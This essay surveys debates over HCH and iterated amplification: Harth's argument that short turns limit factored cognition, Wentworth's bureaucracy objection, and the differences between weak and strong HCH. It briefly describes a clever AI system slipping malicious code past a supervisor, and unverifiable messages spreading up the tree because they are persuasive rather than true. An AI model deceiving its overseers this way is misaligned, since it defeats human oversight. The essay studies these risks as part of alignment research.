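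A day near the bottom of the tree is easy to imagine. Someone receives an equation and a rule for changing coordinates, and must check whether the equation keeps its form. He can do this by following instructions, even if he isn't fluent in the mathematics. Days near the top are harder to imagine. The top person has never seen calculus, yet his ten questions must lead the people below him to invent it, apply it to gravity, and later suspect that space is curved. Anyone who needs a new method must first learn it from his brief. If that takes six hours, he has two hours left to use the method, and whoever receives his questions must learn it too.

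Pointers would help with this, because Hugh could ask a copy who had already spent a day on the method, which he can't do in weak HCH. Zhu considers a similar case in the FAQ, where someone who doesn't know calculus has to work out how to build a rocket. He thinks this would be difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where the nodes can store knowledge in a shared memory. So Christiano's guess is not evidence that weak HCH could do it, and Zhu's answer counts against the idea that it could.

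Some alignment plans depend on such guesses more than others. In 2023, Christiano compared iterated amplification with the approach of Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and wanted AI systems to help people evaluate the output of other AI systems. He said that Leike's argument for safety "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH", unlike the argument for iterated amplification. Leike's argument relies instead on claims about how well teams of weak agents can hold out against strong ones. Leike was not entirely sure what Christiano meant, but he saw the issue as whether a clever system could slip something harmful, such as malicious code, past a motivated supervisor with an equally clever system to help him. Christiano also thought that iterated amplification was unlikely to scale up indefinitely without major conceptual progress. A commenter in the same discussion had searched for positive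 arguments that HCH is good, found few, and asked for links.

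## The case that cutting thought into short pieces loses something

After describing HCH as a family of schemes with different people and time limits, Rafael Harth wrote a series of posts on whether people can do hard thinking in small pieces. Ought mainly ran experiments on this question, while Harth used mathematics and observations of how people think (Harth, 2020, *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*). He believes he started out a little more optimistic than most people, but by the end he doubted that HCH would work.

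His argument compares H, who has one hour at the top of a tree of people, with D, who thinks alone for a hundred years. Many people find it plausible that D would become superintelligent (far more capable than any human so far), but are less sure about H. If they are right, D must be able to do something that H can't.

H and D both break problems into parts, as does everyone who thinks for more than a moment, so that can't be the difference between them. Someone multiplying 12 by 17 in his head usually works out 10 times 17, then 2 times 17, and then adds 170 and 34. Someone choosing a Christmas present for a friend might rule out a bottle of wine, then ask what her hobbies are or what she has complained about lately. D does this for a century. H doesn't have to divide up the whole problem in advance either. Like D, he can ask one question, read the answer and use it to choose the next question.

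Harth finds two other differences. H can switch between asking and solving only a limited number of times, which Harth calls the alternating problem. What H's copies work out reaches H only as text, which Harth calls the translation problem.

### The alternating problem

In a century D can work through millions of questions, while H has time for perhaps a hundred. But H gets a complete answer to each question, provided it isn't too hard, whereas D may make only a little progress on each of his. Whether this makes up for H's smaller number of questions depends on how much one answer is worth.

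Harth gives every question a difficulty d and treats a person's progress on it as a number that rises with each answer to a subquestion. The person solves the question when his progress reaches d. If each answer added a fixed share of d, say a tenth, ten answers would be enough for any question, however hard. The chess example is a little like this, because Hugh needs one answer for each legal move, usually a few dozen, whether the position is two moves from checkmate or fifty.

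Most problems are different, and Harth gives three examples from mathematics. The first is to write 1/(a + bi) as a real number plus a real multiple of i. Anyone who thinks to ask how to get the i out of the denominator has nearly finished. The second, from a later chapter of the same textbook, is to prove that T² + T + I is never nilpotent when T is an operator on real seven-dimensional space. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times gives zero. Someone solving the problem needs to know that, but has hardly started once he does. The third is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. Looking up what they know about the gaps between primes would bring him almost no closer to a proof. Answering a relevant question therefore solves a much smaller share of a hard problem than of an easy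 one.

Harth proposes instead that an answer is worth a fixed fraction c of the progress a person has already made, because people who understand more ask better questions. A chess player who has studied several lines may notice that her opponent's bishop can trap her queen in most of them, and ask how to deal with the bishop. She could not have asked that at the start. If f(n) is a person's progress after n answers, then

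f(n) = f(n − 1) + c·f(n − 1) = (1 + c)·f(n − 1),

and if he starts with one unit of progress,

f(n) = (1 + c)ⁿ.

Progress grows like money at compound interest. Suppose c is 0.1 and H asks 100 questions in his hour. He reaches 1.1^100, or about 14,000. D asks a million questions but has no tree to answer them, so suppose each one is worth a thousandth as much. He reaches 1.0001^1,000,000, or about 10^43. D needs about 95,000 questions to catch up with H, which leaves him more than 900,000 to ask.

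### Why more levels do not help

In the chess example, every answer in the tree is correct because anyone who receives correct answers can give a correct one. In Harth's model, that holds only up to a certain difficulty. H has an hour, which is enough time for 100 questions. Given perfect answers, he needs 97 questions to solve a problem of difficulty 10,000. A problem of difficulty 20,000 takes 104, so he fails even though every answer he received was right. He could pass the whole problem to a copy, but the copy also has only an hour.

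Adding levels to the tree easily replaces the total thinking time lost to shorter turns. But in Harth's model, no number of levels can compensate if a turn is too short for a person to understand the problem.

H might try to save time by asking a copy what to ask. Harth calls this a meta-question and sees no reason to expect the tree to answer it well. If good questions come from making progress on the problem, the copy has to make progress before he can recommend any, and finding the perfect questions would be about as hard as solving the problem. In Harth's own work, two of the first posts he wrote for the series answered the wrong questions, and he says he wouldn't have realised this without writing them.

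But the questions only have to be better than the ones H would think of himself. A copy could work on the problem for his full hour and then report the most useful question he came across, and H could start from there. How much this helps depends on whether the question is still useful to someone who lacks the understanding that led to it. The question about the bishop would be, since any chess player can see the point of it, but a question that relies on three concepts the copy invented during his hour would be much less useful.

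H could also avoid choosing questions by trying every one. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^20 possible five-word strings, and a tree of 2^100 people could assign about ten billion people to each. Harth excludes such brute force from his argument. Shah, who has trees of that size in mind, was not convinced that Harth should, because he did not expect the reasoning of so many people to look anything like an individual's. Somebody would still have to recognise a good answer. People can do this for a proof by checking it line by line, but it is harder for a new theory that nobody in the tree has time to understand.

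### How much depends on the numbers

The gap between 14,000 and 10^43 depends heavily on the assumption that D gets a thousandth as much from each question as H does. If he got a ten-thousandth as much, he would reach about 22,000, not far ahead of H. At a hundred-thousandth, he would reach only 2.7. Harth picked a thousandth as an illustration, assuming D considers each question for a few seconds. But if D works eight hours a day, he could spend over 17 minutes on each of a million questions in a century.

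H is far more pressed for time. To ask 100 questions in an hour, he has to think of each one, write it down and read the reply in 36 seconds. If he spent six minutes on each, he could ask only ten and would reach 2.6.

Longer turns would help him greatly. In eight hours at the same pace, he would ask 800 questions and reach about 10^33, and after ten and a half hours he would match D's whole century. So the model is a strong argument against short turns, but a much weaker one against a tree in which everyone has a day or two.

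The result also depends on compound growth. If each answer instead added a tenth of a unit for H and a ten-thousandth for D, H would finish at 11 and D at 101. Real progress probably follows neither rule, and Harth himself says that it comes in jumps and varies a lot. A constant c also implies that D never forgets and never runs out of good questions. Because nobody has a scale for measuring difficulty, 10^43 doesn't correspond to any particular achievement.

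The ceiling depends less on the numbers. If understanding takes time to build and everyone has a fixed amount of time, some questions will be too hard for anyone in the tree, unless people can take over understanding that others have built.

### The translation problem

People in HCH can learn from each other's thinking only by reading. Even if the people below H spend a thousand hours on a question, H only reads their answer, and they know only what he had time to write down about the question.

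Zhu's relay depends on how much progress is lost when one person passes notes to the next. If the notes preserved all of it, eleven people working for an hour each, one after another, would overtake D in Harth's model. But suppose that a person can absorb at most M units of progress from notes in half an hour. In the other half hour he can ask fifty questions, which raise his progress to about 117M. The next person can't absorb more than M either, so he gets no further, and the relay never passes about 117M, however long it runs.

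People also leave things out because they don't know what matters. Suppose H asks a question q, and the copy who receives it asks another copy a smaller question, q′. The answer to q′ may matter more to H's problem than the answer to q. But the copy answering q doesn't know what H is working on and may leave it out, and H sees only the finished answer to q. Harth believes that one of the main concepts in his series began as a footnote. He could give it a larger role because he was writing the whole series. Someone writing only the surrounding paragraph might have left it as a footnote.

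A reader of the series pointed out that much of what people know comes to mind only when something prompts it. Someone may sit silently through a meeting until a colleague suggests an idea, then speak up because he tried it last week and it failed. A node in weak HCH is like a person who presents his report and leaves the room, so he can't speak up when his knowledge becomes relevant. In strong HCH, H could call him back, but only if H suspected there was something to ask.

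Meta-questions also become harder as the hour goes on. At the start, H can ask how to approach his problem. Half an hour later, he has to ask how to continue given everything he has found out, and describing it uses up much of the time he has left. He will therefore get little help in deciding what to ask next, and must quickly find the next useful question himself at every stage of every problem.

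Harth doubts that people can always break a problem into useful parts, because they get stuck. If they could always find a useful subproblem, or divide the search for one into smaller searches, nobody would be stuck for long. When he is stuck, he wants a new way of looking at the problem, not the answer to some question. He suspects that finding the parts may be most of the work of thinking, and the work that people can least easily divide.

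Consulting the tree may help H when he is stuck, since people often get unstuck by talking to a colleague. But a colleague helps partly because he knows different things, while H's copies know only what H knew at the outset, plus whatever he tells them.

### Skills that take years to learn

Harth discusses the loss of skills in *Intuition*, an earlier post in the series. The post starts with an example Shah gave on a podcast. When people asked the Indian mathematician Ramanujan how he had solved a very hard problem on the spot, he said he had asked himself what the answer should be and saw that it should be a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on). Then he asked himself which one, and the answer came to him. It is hard to see how anyone could divide this process among copies.

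Harth thinks Ramanujan was using an ordinary kind of thought. Everyone does some things in a single step without seeing how. People catch a ball without consciously calculating where it will land, and the word "forty" comes to mind when they read 8 × 5. Harth calls these abilities cognitive primitives. On his account, people talk about intuition only when they can't explain the result afterwards. Ramanujan had a primitive that did in one step what most people could not do in a month, and a professional chess player has primitives for judging at a glance how promising a position is.

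Nobody can divide a primitive among copies, because even the person who has it can't see its parts. The tree must get by with Hugh's existing primitives or help him acquire new ones, which usually takes talent and a lot of practice. Harth doubts that mastering a field literally takes 10,000 hours, as people often say, but H can't practice for anything close to that long. At eight hours a day, D could practice for 10,000 hours in under three and a half years, and then do the same for more than 25 other fields. The tree could start with an expert instead of Hugh, but it could not add much to the expert's existing skills.

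A missing primitive matters less when there is a slower way to get the same result. Someone who doesn't know 12 × 17 by heart can still work it out. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* suggests slower methods for several skills that seem hard to divide. To play Go, the tree can search through the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. This works in an infinite tree, but a player typically has about 250 legal moves, so looking only ten moves ahead means examining about 10^24 positions. Harth excludes this sort of brute force. A professional avoids it by seeing at a glance which few moves deserve attention.

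The FAQ suggests that copies could recognise images by looking for features that people have words for, such as a cat's ears. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), by the alignment researcher William Saunders, describes a similar game that Christiano tried. Two players try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One says that it is a cat because it has pointed ears. To defend this, the player says that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler, and if the players end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that a tree could classify images by following the same steps in reverse.

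Three rounds are not much evidence, and the players have a large advantage over the tree. They have seen the cat, so they know that the ears are worth mentioning. People who each see a few pixels would have to discover that there were ears. Harth makes the same distinction about debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He is fairly optimistic about debate because the debaters can supply the right subquestions and the judge only has to assess the answers. In HCH, people have to find the subquestions themselves.

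The FAQ's answer is weakest on translation between languages. Zhu reports that Christiano said one will probably have to rely at some point on the fact that X commonly leads to Y, without being able to break it down further.

### Skills that small pieces put out of reach

The translation example comes up in a discussion between Christiano and Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on his proposals. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai (2018) worries that splitting up a task could keep Hugh from using skills he already has. A translator's knowledge may be stored in his brain in a way that lets him use it only when he reads a whole sentence in context. If several copies of him each get a few words, none of them can use that knowledge, and the tree translates worse than he would alone. Dai thinks the same may be true of understanding a request or judging how to carry it out. Language is full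 of ambiguities that someone with a shallow grasp of it doesn't notice, so the copies would take things too literally without realising it.

Christiano accepted the loss. "I propose to go on breaking tasks down anyway," he wrote, describing the result as replacing the human with an "impoverished overseer". He hoped the system could make up for lost skills by drawing on outside sources, such as human translators. In a later discussion he added that a tree without a particular skill could relearn it from scratch if it had the right data. He cared mainly about whether people who had never trained for a task could still work out how to do it.

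How much of a skill is lost depends on the size of the pieces. Christiano was considering very small ones, to make it harder for a harmful message to corrupt its reader. He guessed that allowing each person 10^8 possible messages would probably be safe, and that allowing 10^30 would probably be unsafe. Saunders calculates that these limits correspond to roughly 10 and 38 words of typical English. Ordinary HCH has no such limit, so a copy of a translator who receives a full page can translate every sentence on it as well as he ever could. Dai's objection still applies when the material is too long for one person to take in, such as a novel whose last chapter changes what a word in the first must mean.

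### Could people who know only arithmetic invent modern methods?

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) imagined such a system in which each person works for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and is clever enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. He thought this system could not invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes without writing out the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian).

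He admitted that Hessian-free optimisation was already out of date, but he chose it because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for an engineer to use it. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but they have to understand calculus mathematically to design something with the method. Even if a good enough comparison existed, someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

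Yudkowsky ruled out one way of meeting the challenge, which was for people to run an intelligent computer program by following rules mechanically. People can carry out any computation this way without understanding it, but the program would then be doing the thinking. He compared this to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese by following written instructions. His main concern was that people can't apply their values to something they don't understand. But he also doubted that the tree would be very capable. If its members had an IQ of 90 and lived for one day, he wasn't sure they would ever invent fire or the wheel.

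He also questioned the assumption that more thinking always helps. A neural network might play Go slightly better when it runs for longer, but stop improving after a while. Training a second network to start where the first left off, and a third to start where the second left off, would not produce a champion. Likewise, enlarging the tree helps only if people like those in it would keep improving with more thought. Christiano agreed that a tree can't do better than one person thinking for as long as he likes, but he believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even with only a short time each. He suggested running experiments, and thought people working this way could achieve things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation.

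In the comments, one reader argued that the length of each turn was crucial. He thought it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could match any human intellectual achievement. But he did not believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could do what one scientist does in a week, even though together they would have about 30,000 times as much thinking time. A scientist with a week can spend a day or two learning what his predecessors found and the rest adding to it, but ten minutes is too short to catch up. The reader thought that ten-minute scientists could succeed only as "human transistors", carrying out a computation that none of them understood.

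Christiano replied that nobody has to catch up on everything. Suppose a theory has to meet two conditions, A and B. One person can be responsible for A and another for B, while a third reasons about "the theory that meets both". He also argued that anything people can state formally, including calculus, is easy to distribute this way. Intuition lets a mathematician quickly reach results he could also reach slowly by formal steps, and a large tree can use the slower method.

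Another commenter was not persuaded, arguing that someone working on a hard scientific problem keeps in mind where he is, what he has tried and what he thought of it, and learns something from each approach about the others. If none of this can be condensed, a scientist with only a week might spend all of it catching up and have no time left to add anything. Christiano asked for an example of scientific understanding that a group of short-lived people could not share between them.

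Christiano's reply explains well how people in the tree could use calculus, since they can follow written rules. It is less convincing about how they would invent calculus, and his guess about general relativity had the same weakness. Somebody had to understand the problems well enough to want such rules before looking for them.

### Harth's prediction

Harth tentatively concluded that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent without brute force. He extended this conclusion to strong HCH, which he thought would help with missing context but not with the other problems. He was 85% confident that Ought would not demonstrate anything roughly equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook, using a structure like strong HCH and people who did not know the material and had at most thirty minutes each. Before he wrote the series, his confidence would have been 50% to 60%. He said that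 if Ought succeeded, he would be wrong and it would be very good news.

Saunders had posed nearly the same question in 2018, with fifteen minutes per person, to find out whether people can break tasks down competently at all. Solving a textbook exercise is a far more modest goal than superintelligence, since an ordinary student can often do it after a few months' study. But an experiment with real people can use only a small tree. Shah did not expect a small group to solve such exercises without extra tricks, such as software that divides up some of the questions automatically, and he thought iterated amplification might work even if nobody ever managed the demonstration. Success would therefore have been strong evidence against Harth's view, but failure would have been much weaker evidence about what a tree of 2^100 people could do.

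## The objection that bureaucracies work badly

Harth's argument is about how much one person can understand in a short turn. In August 2022, John Wentworth objected instead to the way the people in the tree have to work together. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, in which every copy of Hugh manages the copies below him, and expected it to fail for the same reasons ordinary bureaucracies do.

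He labelled the deliberately one-sided post a rant and warned readers that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He argued more carefully in the comments, where Wei Dai and Rohin Shah pressed him.

### When everyone means well

A defender of HCH can say that real bureaucracies suffer from office politics, while Hugh's copies only want to help him. Wentworth replied that most officials are decent people who want to help too. He thinks large organisations fail mainly because coordination and good ways of dividing up work are scarce.

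He had explained why in two essays in 2020. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, he describes failures in which nobody was hiding anything. A car dealership's marketing department advertises particular cars, but the salespeople sit elsewhere and don't know what to say when customers call about them. When US forces invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an army officer who wanted to reach the marines on the other side of the island had to find a pay phone and route the call through Fort Bragg, in the United States. Wentworth also points out that people whose main job is to coordinate others, such as managers and property developers, tend to earn a lot, which suggests that few people do it well.

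His other essay, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, is about translating between what one person wants and how another person or system works. He once listened to a web designer ask an engineer to put something at the top of a page and leave everything else where it was. The engineer said this would push everything else down. They argued for half an hour because the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down, so the same request meant different things to them.

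Two copies of Hugh would not have had this argument, because they would have learned the same software. Copies start with the same vocabulary and assumptions, so they have much less to translate. But each copy forms new concepts as he works, so Harth's translation problem returns.

### Knowledge in separate heads

Wentworth's business owner knows what he wants from a contract but doesn't know the law, so he relies on a lawyer who doesn't know the business. Suppose the owner hopes to sell the firm in two years. He doesn't think to mention this when he asks for a supply contract, and the lawyer doesn't think to ask. The contract lets the supplier withdraw if the firm changes hands. An owner who knew the law would have noticed the danger when he read that clause. Wentworth has seen the same problem with product designers who can't program, and with mortgage customers whose salesman sincerely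 wants to find them the best loan. Solving it could make people a lot of money, so he takes the lack of a general solution as evidence that it is hard.

The example fits HCH only in part. Every copy of the owner knows about the planned sale, so any copy who understands the clause can see the danger. But the copies lack legal knowledge, and the tree contains no lawyer to supply it. The example is closer to Cotra's proposed exercise, where the AI model takes the lawyer's place.

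A commenter who had worked on many hardware projects gave an example that fits HCH better. Ten people can design a more complex device than any of them could alone, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the design. The best fix for a laser problem may be to change an algorithm, and a chip problem may disappear when someone realises that the customer doesn't need what the specification demands. The commenter thought that if a hundred people each worked a tenth as long, the project would collapse because nobody would understand it well enough.

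Suppose the project takes 1,000 hours of work and a person needs ten hours to learn the whole design. Ten people who work 100 hours each spend 100 hours learning between them and have 900 left. A hundred people who work ten hours each spend all their time learning. If they skip the learning, the person with the laser will keep trying to fix the laser. Making them copies of one person wouldn't help, because they need to share knowledge about this project that nobody had when it began.

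Another commenter pointed out that companies still achieve things that individuals can't. Start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator sell for amounts roughly proportional to their number of employees. Wentworth replied that companies often succeed first and hire afterwards, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He did not deny that a hundred people can do more in a month than one person, since they work a hundred times as many hours, but he doubted that they could if each of them had only a small, simple task. Assembly lines show that some problems divide well, but the tree could fail if nobody can divide one crucial part of a problem.

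A third commenter guessed, from a handful of projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so a hundred people get ten times as much done as one. By this rule, the 1.1 billion people in cousin_it's tree would achieve in a day what one person achieves in about 33,000 days, or 91 years. The estimate is very rough, since none of those teams had more than about a hundred people. But even if the tree's 3 million years of thinking achieved only as much as one person does in 91 years, the tree could always have more levels, so to show that HCH fails, Wentworth needs a fault that adding people can't fix.

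### Messages that are good at being passed on

One such fault could come from how people choose what to pass on. Wentworth drew on *Unconscious Economics*, an essay about how incentives can change a group without changing anybody's intentions. If a video site pays by the view, people who naturally write sensational titles get more views and money and gain influence over other video makers, so such titles spread even though nobody set out to mislead.

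In HCH, messages compete for room in the answers. Suppose a copy of Hugh far down the tree ignores his question and instead returns a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, with an argument for it. The copy above finds this compelling and includes it in his own answer. The next copy up receives several such messages and passes on the one that seems most important. This happens at every level, so the messages that reach the top are the ones people were most inclined to pass on. Being true may help a message spread, but so does being alarming or hard to refute in the time available, even if everyone in the tree is honestly doing his best.

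Small differences between messages can have large effects. A message from the bottom of cousin_it's tree reaches the top only if eight people in turn pass it on. Suppose each of them passes on an ordinary remark one time in ten and a gripping one nine times in ten. The gripping message is then 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as likely to reach the top. If one person in a million on the bottom level writes a gripping message, there will be a thousand such messages, and about 430 would reach the top if there were room. Another level would bring ten times as many people who might write something even more gripping.

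These messages only have to do better than competing messages, which is much easier than being copied exactly, as Christiano's virus V must be.

Selection can also favour the truth. Each person might check a proof before passing it on, and pass on nine in ten valid proofs but only one in ten faulty ones. A valid proof would then be 43 million times as likely as a faulty one to pass eight checks and reach the top. Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest for claims that nobody can check in one turn, such as a warning about an unfamiliar danger.

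Copies of one person may be more vulnerable to this than a mixed group. In an ordinary office, an argument that convinces one official may fail to convince the next, but in HCH every reader has the same weaknesses. Hugh could decide to ignore everything he didn't ask about. That would stop the urgent message at the first step, but it would also stop a true warning that someone had divided the problem badly.

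Wentworth also expected Hugh's copies to leave out evidence against their own answers, as people often do without meaning to. An answer is more convincing without that evidence, so it is more likely to be passed on.

### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH himself, but he thought Wentworth relied too heavily on intuitions about existing institutions. Unlike the people in HCH, the people in those institutions have different interests, even when most of them are consciously trying to help, and are expensive enough that institutions have to economise on them.

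His first point comes from the economics of firms and markets. Economists ask why large firms exist when everyone could work as an independent contractor. As Wei Dai reads their theories, the explanations all depend on people having different interests. A contractor may hide his true costs, for example, or a supplier may raise prices once a customer depends on him. The standard argument against monopolies also depends on a conflict of interests. A monopolist who can make something for $10 may charge $20, so a customer who would have paid $15 goes without, although both would have gained from a sale at $12. If everyone in these models had the same interests, all or most of the waste would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist. Copies of Hugh who all want to answer his question have very nearly the same interests.

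The second point concerns Wentworth's claim that coordination is scarce. If coordinators are free, HCH can have any number of them. Wentworth answered that if extra coordinators kept being useful, he would expect real institutions to spend most of their budgets on them, and they don't. He admitted that there could be other explanations. Managers may hire too few coordinators because they don't want rivals for their influence, and very good coordinators are extremely expensive. So he gave the second point some weight.

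Even if Hugh could add as many coordinators as he wanted, each would have the same short turn as everyone else. He could assign a copy to explain the laser to the person working on the algorithm, but the copy would first have to understand both and might run out of time.

### Giving credit without rivalry

Wentworth had studied the same economics and come to a different conclusion. He thought organisations were limited mainly by the difficulty of credit assignment, or working out whose contribution led to a success or failure. Economists usually treat this as a matter of incentives, but he thought the information mattered at least as much. A steelmaker can learn from the price of steel how badly other people need it, which he would want to know even if everyone shared a single goal.

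A commenter supported him with an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates had been spending hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and meeting friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Although they all trusted each other to report honestly, the price still saved a lot of negotiation, because each person could see from it how much their outings cost the others.

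Wei Dai accepted that prices carry information, but added that people with different interests distort prices for their own benefit and so miss deals that would have helped both sides. Copies of Hugh wouldn't do this. They might have to work hard to find out what others needed, but HCH has unlimited free labour. Wei Dai also asked how Wentworth could use real institutions as evidence about HCH when everyone in them has a reason to claim too much credit.

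Wentworth replied that in some groups people hardly do this. He had worked at several start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. This is some evidence that conflicting interests aren't the only cause of such problems. But his colleagues were different people with different training, and he didn't claim that their problems made them worse than one person working alone. He thought a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he could alone.

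Shah added that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, whereas if Hugh practises a procedure before anyone copies him, every copy already knows it. Wentworth accepted this, and thought that if HCH depended on this, researchers should say so and test it on people. Shah also argued that a tree of 2^100 people could use methods that no real organisation can. Wentworth was unconvinced, since in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow. He thought a large group of copies of himself would do fine, but mainly because they would not involve most of the copies in the work.

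### Spending 99% of the effort on checking

Wentworth had already debated a similar point in December 2021, in the comments on one of his research plans. One commenter thought bureaucracies fail because bosses simply give orders, whereas a person in HCH reads the reports from below and makes up his own mind. Wentworth replied that officials have a lot of discretion, and that some bureaucracies exist to help one person at the top make decisions. He gave government intelligence agencies as an example, and said that as far as he knew they worked no better than other bureaucracies.

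Another commenter, Joe, agreed with most of this but thought it showed only that HCH would be inefficient. HCH was never meant to be efficient, and it could spend more than 99% of its time on checking. In cousin_it's tree, the remaining 1% is still about 30,000 years of thinking, and two more levels would make up for the time spent on checking. Joe imagined something like science, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other's work. He would have the top person pass a hard question, undivided, to a community of researchers, who would need the pointers of strong HCH to work together. Joe thought the objection was stronger against a real system trained by iterated amplification, which wouldn't have the resources for anything so elaborate.

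Wentworth replied that some mistakes survive any amount of checking. If Hugh can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud, he probably can't tell whom to trust to judge experts either. And if the top person has described his problem badly, nobody below him can be sure what he wants. Software developers, for example, often build the wrong thing even after a manager has explained the whole problem to them.

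The regress about experts is less serious for work that Hugh can check himself, such as a proof. But if ten teams agree on a theory that takes months to understand, he can't tell whether they are right or share a blind spot.

Wentworth also complained that whenever someone found a problem with HCH, its defenders replied that the people in it could take some precaution. He wanted the full list of precautions in advance. Joe answered that if anyone could write that list, they would hardly need people in the tree. Joe was assuming a hand-picked team with good tools at each node, and he was fairly confident that, with HCH's help, the team would find suitable precautions within a couple of weeks. Wentworth thought HCH couldn't help with this, because a team that doesn't know which questions matter won't learn from watching HCH that it has missed one.

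That argument seems too strong. People often discover an oversight simply by thinking for longer, and HCH is supposed to provide more thinking. But the argument does imply that nobody can confirm from the answers alone that the list is complete.

In the 2022 discussion, a commenter suggested giving everyone in the tree a laboratory. Without experiments, people in the tree may never find evidence against a persuasive falsehood. With a laboratory, if someone far down the tree claims that an alloy melts at 900 degrees, the copy above can heat a sample to check. Wentworth said that he would be much more optimistic about such a tree, though he expected people to avoid tests that might prove them wrong. A laboratory would also be less useful for questions about what Hugh ought to value.

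### Faults that a long thinker would share

One person thinking for a long time has no subordinates to misunderstand him. He can study law for several years and then judge the contract himself, and he can learn about both the laser and the algorithm. But he has to understand his old notes, which after two centuries may be as hard to follow as a stranger's report.

Selection can also mislead the long thinker, because he has a vast number of thoughts over a century and the ones he returns to may be gripping rather than true. He may explain away evidence against his favourite theory, and since he keeps his memories, an obsession could distort everything he thinks afterwards. A copy of Hugh in another branch of the tree would start without that obsession. However, the long thinker can return to a suspicious argument after ten years of further study, while a copy of Hugh has to decide what to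 do with it before his turn ends.

A person thinking for a long time without a laboratory would also have no experiments to correct him, and he too might never think of the most important question. Wentworth accepted that his argument about missing questions applies to a person's own reasoning. He still preferred long reflection because it would do as well as the person would have done anyway, whereas dividing the work might create new gaps that nobody would notice.

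## What repeated messages and shared memory would change

Many of these objections are about weak HCH, where nobody can ask a copy of Hugh follow-up questions. Christiano proposed strong HCH in a post of that name so that nodes could return to a copy and refer others to him.

### Talking to the same copy again

In Ought's description, Hugh starts with a reference, @1, to a copy who has not yet received any messages. He sends @1 a question and gets back an answer and a new reference, @2, to the same copy as he is after answering. If Hugh sends a follow-up question to @2, he gets another answer and @3. The old references keep working. If he goes back to @2 and asks something else, the copy has no memory of the exchange that led to @3.

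Such a reference serves as a pointer when a node puts it in a message. In Harth's example, someone asks one copy about a problem, knows that another copy already has insights into part of it, and includes a pointer to that copy. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky recalls Christiano describing people who live for one day and pass around each other's phone numbers.

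Suppose a copy of Hugh has spent six hours learning a method and has developed hunches about when it works. In weak HCH, only his written answer remains. In strong HCH, a thousand nodes can each consult him as he was after those six hours, and he can tell them things he never thought to write down. Strong HCH also lets people clarify questions. If Hugh includes a pointer to himself, whoever receives his question can ask what he wants the answer for, or which units to use.

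How much repeated messages add depends on whether each one gives the copy more time. If each message came with a fresh day, Hugh could tell one copy to carry on 36,500 times, and that copy would become a long thinker with a century of work behind him. The tree would then match the long thinker only because it contained one. Yudkowsky's challenge about Hessian-free optimisation rules this out by giving each person one day in total, across all conversations. Under that rule, the copy who has learned the method has two of his eight hours left. A thousand nodes can each use those two hours differently, but no version of him ever has more than eight hours' experience.

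Experimenters can't save a real person's state of mind and return to it later, so Ought would have a different worker answer each message, using the record of the conversation so far, to approximate talking to the same copy again.

### Separate conversations or one shared memory

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu describes strong HCH as having nodes that communicate directly and can all read and write a shared external memory. In Ought's account, however, a person can affect others only through the messages he sends and the answers he returns. Talking to a copy creates a new version of him and leaves the old one unchanged. If a hundred nodes consult the same copy, they have a hundred separate conversations, and the copy in each knows nothing of the other 99. With a shared memory, each person could record his findings where the others would see them.

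Ought kept the conversations separate so that each person's job would be easy to state. He should return whatever most helps the person who asked. If he could also change a record that people in distant branches relied on, his job would be harder to define, because he might help the person who asked while misleading someone he had never heard of.

Ought does consider keeping each worker's page of notes open after he has answered. Later workers would each make a small improvement to one page, or pass if they saw none to make. When an answer changed, the software would mark the asker's page as out of date, and another worker would revise it. Corrections could then spread through the tree, whereas in weak HCH an answer is final. But each worker would still see only one page, and an algorithm would have to choose which. Ought thinks that going through all the pages repeatedly might be good enough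 if efficiency doesn't matter.

### Designing a rocket without calculus

Zhu thinks strong HCH could manage his rocket example, which weak HCH would find difficult, because knowledge could accumulate in the shared memory.

Suppose Hugh has to design a rocket that reaches 9 kilometres per second, and he asks a copy how much fuel it needs. The copy knows that a rocket moves forward by throwing burnt fuel backwards. The rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so a kilogram of fuel adds more speed at the end than at the start. The copy can account for this without calculus by imagining that the rocket throws out 1% of its remaining mass at a time, at 3 kilometres per second. Each throw adds about 0.03 kilometres per second, so the rocket needs 300 throws, which leave 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, of its original mass. The copy reports that, ignoring gravity and air resistance, about 95% of the rocket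 must be fuel.

This took only arithmetic, but the copy had to think of dividing the burn into small steps. Someone in another branch needs the same idea to work out how hot the engine wall gets, and has to think of it himself. Hugh received only the figure of 95%, so he can't tell him about it.

With a shared memory, the first copy could write a page on how to add up something that keeps changing, using the fuel calculation as an example. The person working on the engine wall finds the page and uses the method within minutes. A later visitor repeats the fuel calculation with steps of 0.5% and gets 4.94%, and another uses steps of 0.1% and gets 4.97%. Someone notices that the results are approaching a fixed number and wonders whether it can be found directly. A direct method exists and gives 4.98%. The visitors have started to develop calculus together, by each reading a page and adding a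 line.

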